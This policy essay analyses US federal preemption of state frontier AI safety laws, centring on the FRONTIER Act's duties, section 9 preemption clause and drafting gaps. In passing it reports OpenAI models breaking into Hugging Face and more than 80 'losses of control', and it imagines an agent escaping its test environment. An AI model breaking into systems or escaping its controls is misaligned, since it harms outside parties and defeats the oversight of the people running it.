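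Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in September 2025 that conflicting state AI laws had not yet become a real problem and that no single state was close to setting national policy. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of large models, where the market is national and the government was already building expertise. They suggested starting with transparency. They also warned supporters of faster innovation that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say of the agencies that oversee nuclear power and medicines.

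Three states have since passed frontier laws, so Congress may be near what the two call the "sweet spot," when state laws have started to multiply but are not yet entrenched. The closest parallel is car regulation, where one dominant state acted first and companies worried most about the states that might follow. The Vermont precedent is a poor fit because experts do not agree that frontier models are harmless.

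### From the White House framework to a House draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reports. EPIC said it offered little protection, while Matt Schruers of CCIA welcomed its urgency.

The administration showed in Utah that it could sometimes stop state legislation without preemption. On February 12 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The kinds of federal statute described here would not prevent such a letter.

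In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the draft would have imposed duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In return, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while states could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for three years, more than 20 times what California's Department of Justice requested to carry out SB 53.

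Two technology trade associations supported the draft. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed the limits on states. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, who feared that fifty different state laws would make the United States fall behind China. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year bar. They predicted that technology companies would use it in court against many kinds of state measures. The bar did reach beyond safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said it would displace a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, as well as parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

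The legal research institute LawAI thought that Congress should reject the draft as written but that a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it preempted fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

A three-year limit on preemption would protect the states less than it appears to, because companies that have gone three years without state rules will lobby hard to extend the preemption. The usual model is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which the Center for American Progress contrasts with the AI moratorium because the act covered one well-defined activity and had an end date. Congress passed it in 1998 as a three-year measure, extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

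### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into eleven bills so that each could go to the right committee, and put the safety rules into a separate one. They introduced the safety bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the state laws.

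Every frontier developer would have to report incidents and publish a short report with each new model. A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill defines a large developer as one that, over the past three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up that has spent $3 billion and taken in $100 million would count as large, though it would not face SB 53's main duties. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization".

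This organization would have a harder job than an Illinois auditor because it would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. No other federal official, including the President, could use another process to restrict a model on that ground.

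The bill's list of reportable incidents includes "loss of control" of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, even if no one is injured. On an ordinary reading, the federal bill could have made each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to California reportable.

In exchange, section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The clause sets no end date. The three-year limit that Keith's account of the December panel attributes to the bill was in the June draft.

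Savings clauses would still let states apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. California's suit against OpenAI could therefore continue under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, though any part that relied on a breach of SB 53 would be at risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections, the state's voluntary scheme for auditors, and its law on training data fall outside the three areas.

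State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue under the federal act. Each day would count as a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a company that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe $30 million. Under the bill's verification section, a state could not start a case over violations that the US Attorney General was already pursuing, and a federal suit would pause a state suit that came first. An administration friendly to a company could hold up state suits by suing the company and arguing the case weakly.

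Bullock proposed that preemption should match the scope of the accompanying federal rules, so that a federal transparency duty displaces only state transparency laws. Section 9 comes close, but it protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. If better methods let a company match a dangerous model with a third of that computing power, the company would have no federal duties, and no state could require it to publish a safety plan.

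The federal duties on frameworks and audits begin a year after enactment, but section 9 has no delay, so California could lose its framework duty up to a year before the federal one replaced it. The word "new" is also unclear. It might mean any duty that federal law does not already impose, or it might mean only duties that states adopt after the act passes, which would let SB 53 survive. The sponsors clearly meant the first, and the ban on enforcing as well as adopting state laws supports that reading, but a judge would decide.

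The bar may be narrower than its sponsors intended. All three areas concern what developers disclose, whom they let check their work and what they report. A state law that directly forbade releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, does not clearly fall within any of them. Developers would argue that such a law conflicts with the federal scheme, and they might well win, but it would be odd for Congress to displace the milder state laws expressly and leave courts to infer that it had also displaced the strictest one.

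### Trahan's floor

On November 19, 2026, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a new summary of the bill that replaces the ceiling with floor preemption, so federal law would override only weaker state laws. As of November 29 she had not released the full text. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

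At the December panel, Schruers did not rule out some form of preemption. He said the question was whether the country had a harmonised national approach, and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. A federal floor would provide a harmonised approach only if states chose not to go further. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the original bill. Alan Butler of EPIC thought a strong enough federal law could set a common standard and leave direct conflicts to the ordinary rules of conflict preemption, which would make an express preemption clause largely unnecessary.

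Before the panel, Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". That can be hard to decide because one law can be stricter in some ways and looser in others. Suppose the federal act required developers to report any loss of control within 15 days. New York requires a report within 72 hours, but only if someone is hurt. A judge who compared the two laws overall might find that New York's is not more protective because it covers too little, while under a rule-by-rule comparison developers would have 72 hours to report when someone is hurt and 15 days otherwise.

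Federal health privacy law has used the second method for more than twenty years. The rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act give way to "more stringent" state laws and define that term for each kind of provision. The method is workable, though hospitals have to know both the federal and state rules.

Congress could instead let a federal agency decide, as it did with car emissions, but this would be riskier for the states. The first Trump administration withdrew California's permission to set its own standards for greenhouse gases from cars in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. A Commerce Department that shared the current White House's view of state AI laws could find that few of them were more protective than federal law. If the statute doesn't specify who decides, federal judges will. States would probably prefer that, because since *Loper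 Bright* judges would not have to accept the department's opinion.

A floor would not necessarily add much paperwork for companies, because all three state laws let developers follow a designated federal standard for at least some duties. The FRONTIER Act includes both the audits and the incident reports that Illinois law requires of such a standard, so if Illinois accepted it, the federal filing could replace the state one. California and New York could accept it only for incident reports.

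### Writing a statute that lasts

In January 2024, when the Court heard *Relentless v. Department of Commerce*, the companion case to *Loper Bright*, Justice Kagan asked about a hypothetical AI law. WatersTechnology's *Chevron’s absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US* describes the law as a sweeping bill with "all kinds of delegations" to agencies. Those delegations would be safe under the rule the Court later adopted, but problems would arise over points that Congress did not foresee and so delegated to no one.

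The FRONTIER Act authorizes an official to define one term in detail but leaves another to the courts. Without that authority, an agency could easily lose in court over whether a retrained model counts as a new one. The bill requires a new safety report after a "substantial modification", defines that term in general words and orders the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set detailed criteria within 180 days. A judge would check only that the criteria fit the definition and that the official reasoned properly. However, the bill neither defines "loss of control" nor tells anyone to define it. If a developer and the department disagreed over whether an agent that escaped its test environment for ten minutes was out of control, a judge would decide the best reading of the term. Congress could give that question to the Under Secretary by adding one sentence to the bill.

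Congress also has to specify how the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending can change. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. This fits poorly with the bill's instruction to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to consider advances in efficiency, because greater efficiency is a reason to lower the computing threshold. Companies have good reason to fear an official who could extend the law to small firms, but Congress could address that by allowing reductions only down to a stated minimum. The inability to lower thresholds would matter less if states could exceed the federal requirements, since a state could then set a lower threshold of its own.

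Small drafting errors matter more when judges interpret the law themselves. The provision for raising the computing threshold refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", but the introduced bill numbers its definitions and has no such subsection. A judge would probably recognize the error, because the twelfth definition is the right one and "l" is the twelfth letter, but a company's lawyers would still raise it.

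The FRONTIER Act's penalties should satisfy *Jarkesy* because the government would have to sue for them in court. A company could still argue that Congress had delegated too much of its power, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument against a telephone subsidy programme in June 2025, by six votes to three, and the bill gives the Under Secretary more guidance than many older statutes give agencies. The bill also orders the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. If the department missed the deadline, someone harmed by the delay could ask a court to enforce it. Nobody could do that when the department abandoned its 2024 reporting rule, because no statute had required the rule.

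### What a federal act would do to the shift argument

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. None of the three panelists in December expected a comprehensive law within a year. States may well move first, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of government in six more states.

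The Supreme Court's rulings would not block a law like the FRONTIER Act if Congress passed one. Rubenstein fears that the Court's demand for explicit instructions makes broad statutes harder to write, but two representatives from opposing parties wrote such instructions in a 74-page bill. They disagreed over how much to leave to the states. This supports the view that the gap in federal law comes more from politics than from the courts, though drafting a bill is easier than passing it.

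Rubenstein's point that states gain room when a court strikes down a federal rule would also not hold under a ceiling. Section 9 as introduced puts the bar on the states in the statute, not in the agency's rules. If a court threw out the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for safety frameworks, or an administration wrote very weak ones, the states still could not set their own. Judicial limits on the agency would then leave frontier developers with fewer rules at both levels of government. Under Trahan's floor, a state could fill that gap.
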